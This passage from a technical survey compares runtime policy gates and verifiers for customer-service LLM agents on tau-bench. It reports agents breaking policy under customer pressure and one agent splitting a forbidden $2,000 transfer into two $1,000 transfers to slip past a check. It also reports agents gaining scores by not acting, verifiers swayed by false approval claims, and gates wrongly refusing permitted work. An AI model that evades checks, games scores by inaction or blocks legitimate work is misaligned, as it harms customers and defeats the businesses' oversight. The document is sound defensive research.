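A gate can only block writes, so it can't fix a missing one. It could cause one if the agent gives up after being blocked. The paper doesn't classify the failures that occurred without LedgerAgent, so there is no way to tell whether missing writes became more common with it.

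Some forbidden writes also got past the gate. Most were in the airline domain, where agents gave in to insistent customers and made flight changes or cabin downgrades that the policy did not allow. The ten airline conditions evidently did not cover these cases.

### Restricting the call or the phase

A programmer can divide the conversation into phases and offer the agent only the current phase's tools, instead of checking each write. Putting the verification phase before the execution phase should make an early write impossible. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, used τ-bench's banking tasks to compare this design with a gate. The rule required the agent to successfully log the customer's identity verification before any write.

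Their state machine moves through greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation. Code chooses the phase, and when the agent is about to enter execution without having verified the customer, the code sends it back to verification. The gate leaves the agent free to call any tool at any time and only intercepts writes that come before a successful verification. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the agent in all three versions. It had the documents it needed in its prompt and attempted each task once:

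| Version | Tasks scored | Tasks with a write before verification | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 93 | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.0091 |
| State machine | 90 | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.0155 |
| Gate on writes | 96 | 0% | 0.490 | $0.0224 |

The percentages correspond to four tasks in each of the first two versions. With the gate, none of the 467 write calls ran before verification, which its design guarantees. The difference in success between the gate and no control could easily be due to chance.

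The state machine failed because it checked the phase rather than the call. Its code infers the phase, sometimes wrongly, from signs such as whether the agent has identified the customer. If the code has wrongly inferred that the agent is giving advice or confirming a result, a write does not trigger the verification check. In another test, with a smaller DeepSeek model that had to search for its documents, the state machine made the results worse, with early writes appearing in six tasks that previously had none.

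The restrictions also hindered legitimate work. The agent often needed a tool that the current phase did not offer, and it repeated failed calls about six times as often as without the state machine. The share of writes with correct arguments fell from 72.2% to 53.3%. A typical task needs eight correct writes, so a drop of that size causes many tasks to fail.

The gate also more than doubled the cost per task, which Lim and colleagues attribute to longer conversations. They tested it only on a model that rarely broke the rule. Nobody has tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5, which made a write before verification in 41.7% of tasks, so the gate would have had far more invalid writes to block. Written instructions reduced that model's rate to 15.6%, but its success fell from 0.250 to 0.156. The state machine reduced the rate to 11.7%, but success fell to 0.053.

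Transfers to a human agent count as writes in the violation rates, so some violations may have been harmless. The rates also depend on which model simulates the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash broke the rule in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o mini played the customer and in 10.4% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

### Rules that require reading the conversation

Code can check the log to see whether the verification call succeeded, but deciding whether "fine, go ahead" counts as agreement to a particular refund requires interpreting language. *PolicyGuard* uses a second model for such questions, which takes the policy, the conversation and the proposed write as input. This model marks each requirement on the tool's checklist as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent feedback on what is missing and what to do next.

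The paper lists 43 requirements in τ-bench's airline policy. Code can test 14 of them from the call's arguments alone, and the other 29 depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup. This split overstates the case for using a model to check calls, because 10 of the 29 depend only on a lookup. A code gate with access to the records could therefore test 24 of the 43. The remaining 19 involve the conversation, and some of them don't concern writes at all, such as the rule against offering compensation that the customer hasn't asked for.

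When the researchers removed the conversation from the second model's prompt, the agent failed all 104 runs of tasks that require a write, compared with a 26% pass rate when the conversation was included. Without the conversation, the prompt contained no evidence that the customer had agreed, so the second model could not identify a legitimate write.

In the main airline test, the same model served as both agent and verifier. For comparison, the researchers also let ToolGuard's Python checks block writes:

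| Model | pass^4, no gate | pass^4, ToolGuard | pass^4, PolicyGuard | Median delay per passed check | Extra cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 7.9 s | 0.9 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 11.3 s | 1.2 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 19.2 s | 0.4 cents |

The last column is the total cost increase divided by the number of checks, so it includes the cost of the extra conversation after a refusal. With the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini as the verifier for GPT-5.4, the median delay fell to 2.6 seconds and pass^4 was 52%.

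Nearly all of PolicyGuard's gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. With it, all three models passed all of these tasks in all four runs. Results barely changed on the 26 tasks that require a write. In retail and telecom, PolicyGuard solved one more task out of 114 at k = 4, which is no evidence of an improvement.

Part of the benefit could come simply from reviewing each write before it runs. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 review its own proposed writes with the same policy and checklist. This raised pass^4 from 46% to 50%. The separate verifier reached 58%, which is four more tasks than self-review.

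ToolGuard did worse because it refused too many writes, blocking 71% to 79% of those proposed, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. This is a weakness of its particular rules, since code can be precise, as Reddy and colleagues' airline cancellation gate was. Code is also much faster. Yu and colleagues built a verifier on PolicyGuard's design and compared it with their own code gate. The verifier needed 347 model calls in 250 airline runs and made the runs 74% longer on average, while the code gate decided within microseconds.

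### Mistakes by model verifiers

*PolicyGuard* describes two invalid writes that its verifier passed. In one, the agent claimed that a gift card would cover a $192 fare difference. In the other, it proposed a flight that did not exist on the requested date. The verifier accepted both without the lookup evidence its instructions required. The airline tools rejected both calls, so no record changed. Checks inside the tool are therefore still useful after a verifier, particularly for arithmetic and availability.

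In other mistakes, the verifier was too strict. A customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the verifier blocked the write because the reply was not the single word "yes". In another task, it required the agent to offer insurance again after the customer had already declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed both tasks in all four runs without the verifier, but with it, the model passed the first task once and the second twice.

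Excessive strictness can be much worse than this. *PROBE* (2026) compared a model judge with people on 207 possible policy violations. The judge flagged 77%, while the people flagged 20%. It missed only 4 real violations but raised 121 false alarms, so about three in four of its flags were wrong. This judge reviewed finished conversations, but a gate with the same error rate would refuse far more valid writes than invalid ones.

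A verifier that reads the conversation can also be influenced by what the customer writes. When the simulated customer insisted that a supervisor had already approved the request, PolicyGuard's pass^4 on the refusal tasks fell from 100% to 87.5%, while the agent without a gate stayed at 75%. A code gate that reads only the records avoids this problem, but it can't check whether the customer agreed to the refund.

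### Code for the records and a judge for the conversation

The gate in *Think Before You Act* divides the work between code and a judge. For a proposed cancellation, code calculates how long ago the customer booked and checks whether any of the grounds for cancelling applies. The judge then answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel or only asked what cancelling would involve. A logical formula combines the answers, so a single valid ground is enough.

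The judge, Kev-27B, returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The gate counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less, so doubtful cases pass. The agent gets two chances to revise a refused write, and after that its next proposal runs without a check. This keeps the gate from blocking an agent forever, but an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden write can get it through.

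A test with GPT-4.1 on the 50 airline tasks, with one run per task, separates the components:

| Gate | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Returns every write once, valid or not | 50.0% |
| Judge only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and judge | 72.0% |

The code accounts for most of the gain. Adding the judge to it solved only two more tasks, which could easily be chance.

The second row tests whether a chance to reconsider is enough by itself. It was not enough for GPT-4.1, and a later test with three runs per task gave a similar result, with pass^3 at 26% without a gate, 28% when every write was returned once, and 40% with the full gate. But when the agent was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, returning every write once raised pass^3 from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did. For that agent, the gate's verdicts may have added nothing beyond the second chance.

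The judge costs an estimated $0.0017 per airline task with GPT-4.1 as the agent, compared with $0.0231 when GPT-4.1 also answered the judge's questions. Success was about the same with either judge. Kev-27B takes 2.7 seconds to answer a single request on one graphics processor, which is faster than PolicyGuard's full-size verifiers but far slower than checks written in code.

It also misses most wrong calls. On 260 airline writes with known answers, it caught 32 of the 101 incorrect ones and raised 2 false alarms on the 159 correct ones. The judge in *PROBE* had the opposite balance of errors. The misses are due partly to the high bar for a "no" and partly to the questions, which test whether a call follows the policy. Of the 101 incorrect calls, 42 passed every question's test but were wrong for another reason, such as booking a permitted flight that the customer didn't want.

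In telecom, *Think Before You Act* also runs a check when the agent is about to give up, either by transferring the customer or by declaring that nothing more can be done. The judge looks for required troubleshooting steps that nobody has tried, which addresses the missing actions that were common in LedgerAgent's failures. All eight agents improved in telecom, and pass^3 rose by an average of 16.9 points. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of them, went from 74.6% to 82.5%. The gate on writes was also active, so the gain may not come entirely from the check on giving up. The gain also depends on which model simulates the customer. With gpt-oss-120b in that role, pass^3 changed by −1.8 points (interval −7.9 to +4.4). The researchers left the check on giving up out of the airline tests because in a trial it had objected to 26% of the transfers and refusals in otherwise successful runs.

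## Turning a written policy into checks, and counting wrong refusals

Programmers hand-wrote most of the code checks described so far. Reddy and colleagues needed four for the airline policy, LedgerAgent has 28 across three domains, and someone has to revise them whenever the policy changes. Several teams have therefore used a language model to translate the policy into checks. The translation can omit a rule, which lets forbidden writes through, or make a rule too broad, which blocks permitted ones. Wrong refusals are harder to notice, particularly on the airline tasks, where refusing is often the right answer.

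### Which sentences code can check

Rules differ in what a check has to read:

| What the check has to read | Example from the retail policy | What code can do |
|---|---|---|
| The call's arguments and the stored records | The shop accepts returns only of orders with the status "delivered" | Look up the status |
| The history of the conversation | The agent must first find the customer's ID by email address, or by name and postcode | Search the log for a successful lookup |
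| The meaning of what someone wrote | The agent must list the details of an action and get an explicit yes | Find a "yes", but not judge whether the list was complete |

Only the rule in the top row is state-decidable. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sorts every rule in the three τ²-bench policies in a similar way. Code cannot decide any of the 28 rules in the retail policy from the arguments alone, because most retail calls contain little more than ID numbers. With access to the stored records, it can decide 14. Another 13 depend on the dialogue, and the rule on identifying the customer depends on both the records and the dialogue. Not all of those 13 need judgement. For example, code can enforce the limit of one tool call per turn by counting.

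Some rules prescribe an order of steps. Kang and colleagues count 27 such rules among the 50 in telecom, compared with 2 of 43 in airline and 1 of 28 in retail. For instance, after taking a payment, the agent must verify that the bill's status has changed to "paid" before telling the customer. A check that runs before a write cannot enforce a step that comes after the write. Many telecom steps also take place on the customer's phone, so the agent may not make a write that could be checked.

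### Guards generated from the policy

Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, built ToolGuard, which supplied the checks for the near-miss study. It prepares them before the agent goes into service:

1. A language model collects the policy sentences that apply to each tool. Further passes add missed rules, split compound ones and set aside rules that no check could settle before the call.
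2. For each rule, the model writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't. Cancelling an economy booking made 18 hours ago complies, while cancelling an uninsured one made 36 hours ago doesn't.
3. The model turns the examples into tests with made-up tool results. A test for a booking of three seats might use a flight with two seats left.
4. The model writes a function for each rule. If a type checker or a test finds an error, the model rewrites the function until all tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

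In condensed form, a sample function that Rabinovich and colleagues print for the 24-hour rule does this:

```
within_24_hours(reservation_id):
  r = get_reservation_details(reservation_id)
  return now - r.booking_time < 24 hours
```

A tool's guard calls all of its rule functions and allows the write only if every one succeeds. This is risky for cancellations, which the airline allows if any one of four grounds holds, because ToolGuard splits compound rules, especially where "or" joins the conditions. If two of the four grounds ended up in separate functions, the guard would require both and refuse most permitted cancellations. Zwerdling and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

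They did measure errors at each stage. GPT-4o found 77% of the passages that people had marked as relevant to a tool, and 88% of the passages it picked were relevant. If the model misses a passage, no check enforces the rule in it. Adding an unrelated shop policy to the document lowered the combined score for these two measures from 0.80 to 0.65.

One of the researchers wrote 61 tests for the code by hand, 25 with permitted calls and 36 with forbidden ones. GPT-4.1's guards passed 82% of each tool's tests, on average, when they started from a hand-made list of rules, and 75% when they started from GPT-4o's list. The guards failed more often on permitted calls than on forbidden ones. Zwerdling and colleagues attribute this to invented code that stopped a guard before it finished, which could cause a wrong refusal in use.

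They then ran an agent with the fully automatic guards on 22 of the 50 original airline tasks, ten times each. Success at k = 1 rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks solved in all ten runs rose from 5 to 11. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised the number solved in all ten runs only to 6. But they chose these 22 tasks because the customer asks for something forbidden in each, so the experiment could not measure how often the guards refuse permitted writes.

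Zwerdling and colleagues published ToolGuard in the industry track of EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* now documents it as a component for agents built with Langflow.

Winston, Winston and Just (2026) use a solver instead of generated Python. According to Yu and colleagues, a person and a language model together translate the policy into logical and arithmetic constraints, which the solver tests at every call. *PolicyGuard* reports that if a call fails, the agent gets back a counter-model, a set of values that shows the conflict but not what to do next. The solver evaluates the constraints reliably, but it can't check whether they match the meaning of the policy sentence.

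### The NOMOS compiler

NOMOS is the gate from the study that found violations in 66.3% of airline writes and 30.8% of retail writes. Its language model writes no code. Programmers first write a fixed list of conditions as code, 34 for the three τ²-bench domains, and the model only chooses which condition applies to which tool. Yu and colleagues call NOMOS a compiler because it translates the policy in four passes:

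1. **Parse:** code splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. **Extract:** the language model, gemma-4-26B, proposes candidate rules for each clause. It must put each one in the form "block when" plus a condition from the list. In an earlier version with free wording, some rules came out reversed and blocked the permitted case. The model does the whole pass five times.
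3. **Resolve:** code compares each candidate with the definitions of the tools, and repairs or rejects those that cannot work. It then merges duplicates and keeps the rules that a majority of the five runs produced.
4. **Materialise:** code writes out the remaining rules with their source sentences, and a report of every repair and rejection.

For example, the model picks the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` and the tool `update_reservation_flights` for the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The third pass confirms that both exist and that the tool takes a reservation number, which the condition needs.

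A rule can block a call while a condition holds, such as the ticket being basic economy, or until a condition holds, such as the customer having confirmed. If the fact needed to check the condition is missing, the "while" rule lets the call through and the "until" rule refuses it. The compiler therefore defaults to the "until" form for confirmation and authorisation.

### Defects in the extracted rules

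The five extraction runs produced 79 candidates for airline and 53 for retail. The third pass found these structural defects:

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | "Authenticate first" blocks the lookups that authenticate | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation for read tools | The agent needs a yes before it checks a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
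| The rule reads an argument that the tool lacks | An insurance rule applies to the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can satisfy the condition | The rule requires authentication, but the airline domain has no tool for it | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | – | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The authentication defect would have made the shop's agent useless. The agent identifies a customer with one of two lookup tools, but the rule blocked both until the agent had identified the customer. The repair exempts those two tools from the rule.

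Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained at the end. Most of the candidates removed were duplicates, because the five runs mostly proposed the same rules. Merging duplicates removed 42 airline candidates and 45 retail ones, while the compiler discarded only 27 airline candidates and 3 retail ones outright.

To see what the third pass contributes, Yu and colleagues drew a new set of candidates and switched off all of that pass's checks. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for airline and 3 of the 5 for retail could not work. A stronger extraction model still produced a rule that covered all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call. The gate's software caught that rule when it loaded the file.

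These checks examine each rule separately, so they miss a pair of rules that block each other's lookups. They also can't detect a rule that works but misstates the policy. For example, under the telecom policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. An early version of the compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

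Yu and colleagues look for such errors by running the rules on conversations recorded without a gate. They flag a rule if it would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful runs. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 such calls. The method did not flag the basic economy rule, which also refuses cabin changes that the policy permits.

### Violations and success with the gate on

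With the gate, gemma-4-26B broke a coded rule in 3 of the 116 airline writes that went through (2.6%) and 40 of the 582 retail writes (6.9%). All three airline violations were wrong baggage charges. In retail, 21 of the 40 violations involved two rules the compiler had not extracted, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 broke the confirmation rule, mostly because the compiled version did not cover the tool for changing the address in a customer's profile.

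The effect on success differed between the domains:

| gemma-4-26B | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 39.2% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 20.0% |
| Airline, gate | 47.6% | 40.6% | 37.0% | 34.4% | 32.0% |
| Interval for the airline gain, in points | −1.2 to 18.0 | 2.6 to 24.0 | 2.6 to 25.4 | 0.8 to 25.6 | −2.0 to 26.0 |
| Retail, no gate | 52.4% | 39.0% | 30.7% | 24.6% | – |
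| Retail, gate | 50.2% | 35.2% | 27.9% | 22.8% | – |

The airline gain is significant for k from 2 to 4 but not at k = 1 or k = 5. The small retail losses could all be due to chance. A hand-written set of 16 airline rules gave 42.8% at k = 1, so the automatic translation did at least as well as the manual one.

### Acting correctly or not acting

The airline agent made 353 writes without the gate and 116 with it, in 250 runs each. Yu and colleagues argue that success rose because the gate gave the agent a chance to replan when it attempted a forbidden write. But an agent can also score well on these tasks by doing very little. *PolicyGuard* reports that 26 of the 50 airline tasks require a write, so an agent that never writes would leave the database correct in up to 24 tasks, a success rate of up to 48%.

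*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured such an agent on the original τ-bench. The agent returned empty responses and passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o solved 35% of the airline tasks. Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for τ²-bench, whose reference solutions differ, so the airline figure there could be between about 38% and 48%.

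This baseline casts doubt on several airline results. With their gates, GPT-4o mini reached 42.0% and gemma-4-26B 47.6%, which an agent that never writes might match. The do-nothing agent passed 19 of the 50 original airline tasks. If all 19 are among the 22 that Zwerdling and colleagues used to test ToolGuard, it would have scored 86% on their test, compared with ToolGuard's 68.5%.

The clearest case is Llama-3.3-70B, which Yu and colleagues ran with the same ten airline rules. Its success rate rose from 22.8% without the gate to 46.8% with it, but its writes fell from 1.65 per run to 0.11, or 28 writes in 250 runs. At least 89 of its 117 successful runs therefore involved no write. The 26 tasks that require a write account for 130 of the runs, and the agent can have solved at most 28 of those (22%).

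Many of the usual measures do not reveal this:

| Measure on the airline tasks | Agent that never writes | Llama-3.3-70B with gate | gemma-4-26B with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at k = 1 | up to 48% | 46.8% | 47.6% |
| pass^5 divided by pass^1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Violations among writes | none | 2 of 28 | 3 of 116 |
| Successful runs without a violation | up to 48% | 46.8% | 47.6% |
| Success on tasks that require a write | 0% | at most 22% | not given |

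The ratio in the second row, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of reliability, rose from 0.51 to 0.67 for gemma-4-26B with the gate. Inactivity also raises this ratio, because an agent that never writes is perfectly consistent. Only the last row distinguishes an agent that acts correctly from one that doesn't act.

The replay suggests that the gate interfered with gemma-4-26B's legitimate work. It would have refused 31 of the 43 flight changes and 5 of the 6 bookings in successful ungated runs, mostly because one yes from the user covered several writes. A live agent could ask for another yes and try again, so the actual loss may be smaller. The number of writes is inconclusive, because 116 writes could cover most of the 130 runs that need one.

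Retail provides better evidence that a gate can prevent violations without making the agent inactive. Only about 6% of retail tasks call for no write, so an agent gains little by doing nothing. Gemma-4-26B made almost as many writes with the gate as without it (1.28 per run compared with 1.34), while violations fell from 0.41 to 0.09 per run. Even when one yes is allowed to cover several writes, the share of writes with a violation fell from 13.6% to 5.3%.

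Two studies by Kang and colleagues, *PolicyGuard* and *POLICYGUIDE*, report results separately for the airline tasks that call for refusal and those that require a write. The table shows how many tasks each agent solved in all four runs. ToolGuard uses code to block writes. The *POLICYGUIDE* system turns the policy into a graph of steps, and a second model gives the agent the next step.

| Agent | Tasks | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuide |
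|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24 that call for refusal | 18 | 21 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26 that require a write | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 that call for refusal | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 that require a write | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 that call for refusal | 18 | 19 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 that require a write | 6 | 3 | 12 |

ToolGuard helped every agent with refusals, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably solved fewer than half as many write tasks with it as without it. By the rates Kang and colleagues report, ToolGuard raised GPT-5.4's successful single runs on refusal tasks from 83 to 93 of 96, but lowered them on write tasks from 45 to 22 of 104. GPT-5.4's overall success therefore fell from 64.0% to 57.5% on single runs, but rose on pass^4 because the agent refused more consistently.

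The comparison may be unfair to ToolGuard. Zwerdling and colleagues designed its guards to read the conversation, but *PolicyGuard* describes the guards it tested as having no access to the conversation. Without access to the customer's confirmation, a guard might refuse a write it would otherwise allow.

PolicyGuide's gains on write tasks cannot come from the agent doing nothing. The gains were largest in telecom, where GPT-5.4 went from completing 3 to completing 39 of the 71 tasks that Kang and colleagues say require a write. The guidance cost an average of $0.56 per telecom conversation, and the conversations took about 5.5 times as long.

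### Wrong refusals as a measure

Success on write tasks shows whether a gate does harm, but not which rule is responsible. For that, someone has to examine the refusals. One useful measure is the gate's precision, the share of its refusals that are correct. Another takes the permitted writes as its base:

wrong-refusal rate = refused permitted writes / all permitted writes proposed

Suppose a gate refuses 90% of forbidden writes and 10% of permitted ones. If an agent proposes 20 forbidden and 80 permitted writes, the gate makes 18 correct refusals and 8 wrong ones, so its precision is 69%. A better agent might propose only 10 forbidden writes among 1,000. The same gate then makes 9 correct refusals and 99 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 8%, though its wrong-refusal rate is still 10%. Precision measured on a weak agent is therefore a poor guide to how the gate will perform with a strong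 one.

Both measures need an independent judgement of which writes the policy permits. Yu and colleagues first compared their compiled rules with their hand-written ones, which agreed with all 228 refusals in the airline domain and 153 of 159 in retail. But both sets of rules contain the same mistake about basic economy tickets, which this comparison could not reveal.

They then took the 109 calls that the compiled rules would have refused in successful ungated runs, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge each one against the full policy. The model considered 57 of the calls permitted:

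| Reason for the gate's refusal | Calls judged permitted | Was the refusal wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier write had used up the customer's yes | 48 | Only if one yes can cover several writes |
| The agent had not identified the customer | 6 | No, according to the transcripts |
| The ticket was basic economy | 3 | Yes, because only the cabin changed |

The judge also approved one refusal that was wrong for the same reason as the last three. If the confirmation sentence requires a separate yes for each write, 4 of the 109 refusals were wrong, and the gate's precision on this sample is about 96%. If one yes can cover several writes, 52 were wrong, and precision is about 52%. The sample probably overstates wrong refusals, because every run in it had already passed the benchmark. In 11 further cases, the gate refused a change of cabin for the wrong reason, but the judge found that the call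 broke another rule.

For rules that can be decided from state alone, the gate can be tested without a language model by running the writes from a benchmark's reference solutions through it. Every write in a correct reference solution is permitted, so any refusal is a mistake. This test would have exposed the baggage check whose refusals were right only 5% of the time. It doesn't work for confirmation rules, because reference solutions contain tool calls but no conversation.

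## What agents do after a call is refused

When a gate refuses to cancel Mara's flight, her reservation stays as it was, but she is still in the chat and still wants her money back. What the agent should do next depends on why the gate refused. Sankar and colleagues sorted the refusals by LeanGuard, their guard for τ²-bench, according to what would have put things right. Without technical faults and malformed calls, there were 1,613:

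| What was missing | Right next action | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that belongs to the agent | Use one, or ask the customer to operate the phone | 534 |
| An earlier step | Look up the record or identify the customer, then repeat the call | 298 |
| Correct argument values | Correct the call, and ask the customer if the correction affects them | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | Tell the customer so | 191 |
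| The customer's approval | Ask, and repeat the call after a yes | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | Decline, and offer whatever the policy does allow | 153 |

An agent should repeat a refused call only if something has changed since the refusal. In the airline task where it received one refusal after another, GPT-4o mini repeated refused calls even though nothing had changed. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and give up while a permitted action remains, which is one reason required writes never happen.

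An agent may also look for another way to get the same result, which can be legitimate. When Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a basic economy ticket and then changed the flight, the upgrade met the precondition for the change. The agent that split a forbidden $2,000 transfer into two of $1,000 avoided the check without meeting the precondition.

### LeanGuard's admission rule

LeanGuard bases each decision on a context c, which consists of the proposed call, facts from the database and a log of earlier events. Its policies contain three types of rule. A permit authorises a class of calls, a requirement must hold whenever it applies, and a prohibition rules a call out. With permits p, requirements r and prohibitions f, the guard decides as follows:

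allow(c) ⇔ (p₁(c) ∨ … ∨ pₖ(c)) ∧ (r₁(c) ∧ … ∧ rₘ(c)) ∧ (¬f₁(c) ∧ … ∧ ¬fₙ(c)) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

At least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and none of the evidence the guard needed to evaluate them was missing or malformed.

In Mara's exchange of the shirt in A17, the permit covers the exchange tool. The requirements include that she has identified herself, that she owns A17, that the agent has read its status, that the status is "delivered" and that she has confirmed this exact exchange. If she hasn't confirmed, the guard refuses the call even if every other requirement is met. The τ²-bench policies contain no prohibitions in the formal sense, because Sankar and colleagues wrote every ban as a requirement.

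The last condition covers a common programming mistake. Suppose a rule allows a call only if the ticket is not basic economy, and the cabin is missing from the record. A program with this mistake evaluates "cabin = basic economy" as false and allows the call. LeanGuard treats the missing cabin as an error and refuses the call.

Rules about the log can require that something happened at the previous relevant event, that it happened at least once, or that a condition has held since some event. A rule can also be limited to one record, so reading B20 doesn't satisfy a rule that requires reading A17.

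### What the proof covers

Sankar and colleagues also defined the meaning of these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. They then proved that, for every policy and every context, the guard allows a call only if the call satisfies that definition. The proof rules out bugs in how the guard evaluates the rules, such as in how it handles "ever since". Lean checks the proofs once, when the programmers build the policy, so checking them doesn't delay calls.

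The proof doesn't show that the rules match the airline's policy. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. They cover only the parts of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. If they contained a mistake like the NOMOS checker's ban on all changes to basic economy reservations, every proof would still succeed.

The guarantee also assumes that the software connecting the guard to the database reports facts correctly, and that every write goes through the guard. The proof also doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a separate model call did this in place of a confirmation screen. It sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, in one case omitting a payment limit the customer had set.

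LeanGuard let no forbidden call run, as expected, since it was judged by the same rules it enforces. Sankar and colleagues also tested two other guards. A forbidden call changed a record in 1.6% of runs with ToolSafe, 2.6% with Progent, and 2.0% without a guard. Neither guard's difference from the unguarded rate is distinguishable from chance.

### Bare refusals and refusals with a reason

The two guarded versions differed in what the agent learned from a refusal. A bare refusal gave no reason, while feedback named the failed rules and added the supporting evidence and a hint in plain language, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange. The blocked calls below include the technical faults, and an action counts as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and then carried it out:

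| Model | Blocked calls, bare → feedback | Recovered actions, bare → feedback | Success, no guard | Success, bare | Success, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 426 → 383 | 5 → 5 | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 271 → 144 | 8 → 13 | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91 → 62 | 9 → 12 | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88 → 57 | 9 → 8 | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 107 → 73 | 3 → 10 | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
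| All | 983 → 719 | 34 → 48 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

After a refusal without feedback, the agent's next attempt was the identical call, again refused, in 30% of cases. Feedback lowered this to 22%. It also raised the recovery rate, the share of distinct refused actions that agents recovered, from 5.5% to 9.1%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty. The smallest model accounted for about half of the refused actions and hardly ever recovered. Excluding that model, feedback raised the recovery rate from 9.3% to 17.2%.

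The effect on task success is less certain. The loss of 3.8 points from bare refusals is too large to put down to chance, but the 2.0 points recovered with feedback could be chance, and so could the remaining gap of 1.8 points to the unguarded agents. Each version ran each task only once, and conversations often diverged before any refusal. For Qwen3.8-27B, which did worse with feedback, the two guarded versions had different outcomes on 73 tasks, and in 51 of these the guard refused nothing in either run.

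Nearly all of the lost success was in retail, where the success rate fell from 73.9% without a guard to 66.0% with feedback. Airline and telecom success rose by about 2.5 points each. When Qwen3.5-4B ran a smaller set of tasks four times each, its retail success fell similarly, from 86.9% to 75.0%. A guard has less to prevent in retail because the tools there have their own checks. LeanGuard also has two rules that are stricter than the policy. One of them limits changes to an order, and 158 of the stopped calls broke it. That rule probably blocked some legitimate work, though nobody has rerun the tasks without it.

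### Why most refused actions should not recover

The recovery rate is only 9.1%, but recovery would have been a mistake or impossible for 54% of the 1,613 refused actions. In 344 cases, the action was already done or the policy forbade it. In another 534, the agent had called a tool that wasn't its own, so the refused call should never run.

Correcting an argument produces a different call, which doesn't appear to count as a recovery either. That leaves 483 refusals, or 30%, where the agent should have met a requirement and then made the same call. If the distinct actions had the same mix of causes, about 18% of the recoverable ones recovered after a bare refusal, and about 30% with feedback. This estimate is rough, and some customers will have said no when the agent asked for their approval.

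Feedback led to more recoveries, but runs with a recovered action succeeded about three quarters of the time in both versions. When the guard refused an action and the agent did not recover any, about 35% of runs still succeeded, presumably including tasks where the right answer was to decline.

A fairer measure than recovery rate would compare the agent's next action with the right one for that refusal. An agent that stops trying to cancel a flight after a refusal and explains why would score well on this measure, even though its recovery rate is zero.

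### Searching for a permitted call

For the 252 refusals caused by wrong argument values, the software can look for a correction without the model. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that tries up to 32 alternatives, such as other payment methods or bills, in order of preference. It returns the first one that Lean can prove the policy allows.

There were alternatives to try in 205 of the 252 cases, and the search found a permitted one in 88, or 35% of the 252. The median search time was 2 milliseconds. Most of the corrections were of two types. In 64 cases, a refund went to the order's original payment method instead of another one. In 18, the customer paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

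The search ran on recorded refusals after the conversations had ended, so no agent received its corrections. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the corrected call on its own, and 16 of those 22 runs succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The corrections were therefore often what the task required, although the agents that found them may have been doing better anyway.

After a refusal, the agent should ask the customer before making a corrected call, because the customer may not want what is permitted. For example, someone who asked for a refund to a new card may prefer to keep the goods if the money can only go back to a gift card.

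### Error messages that name a next step

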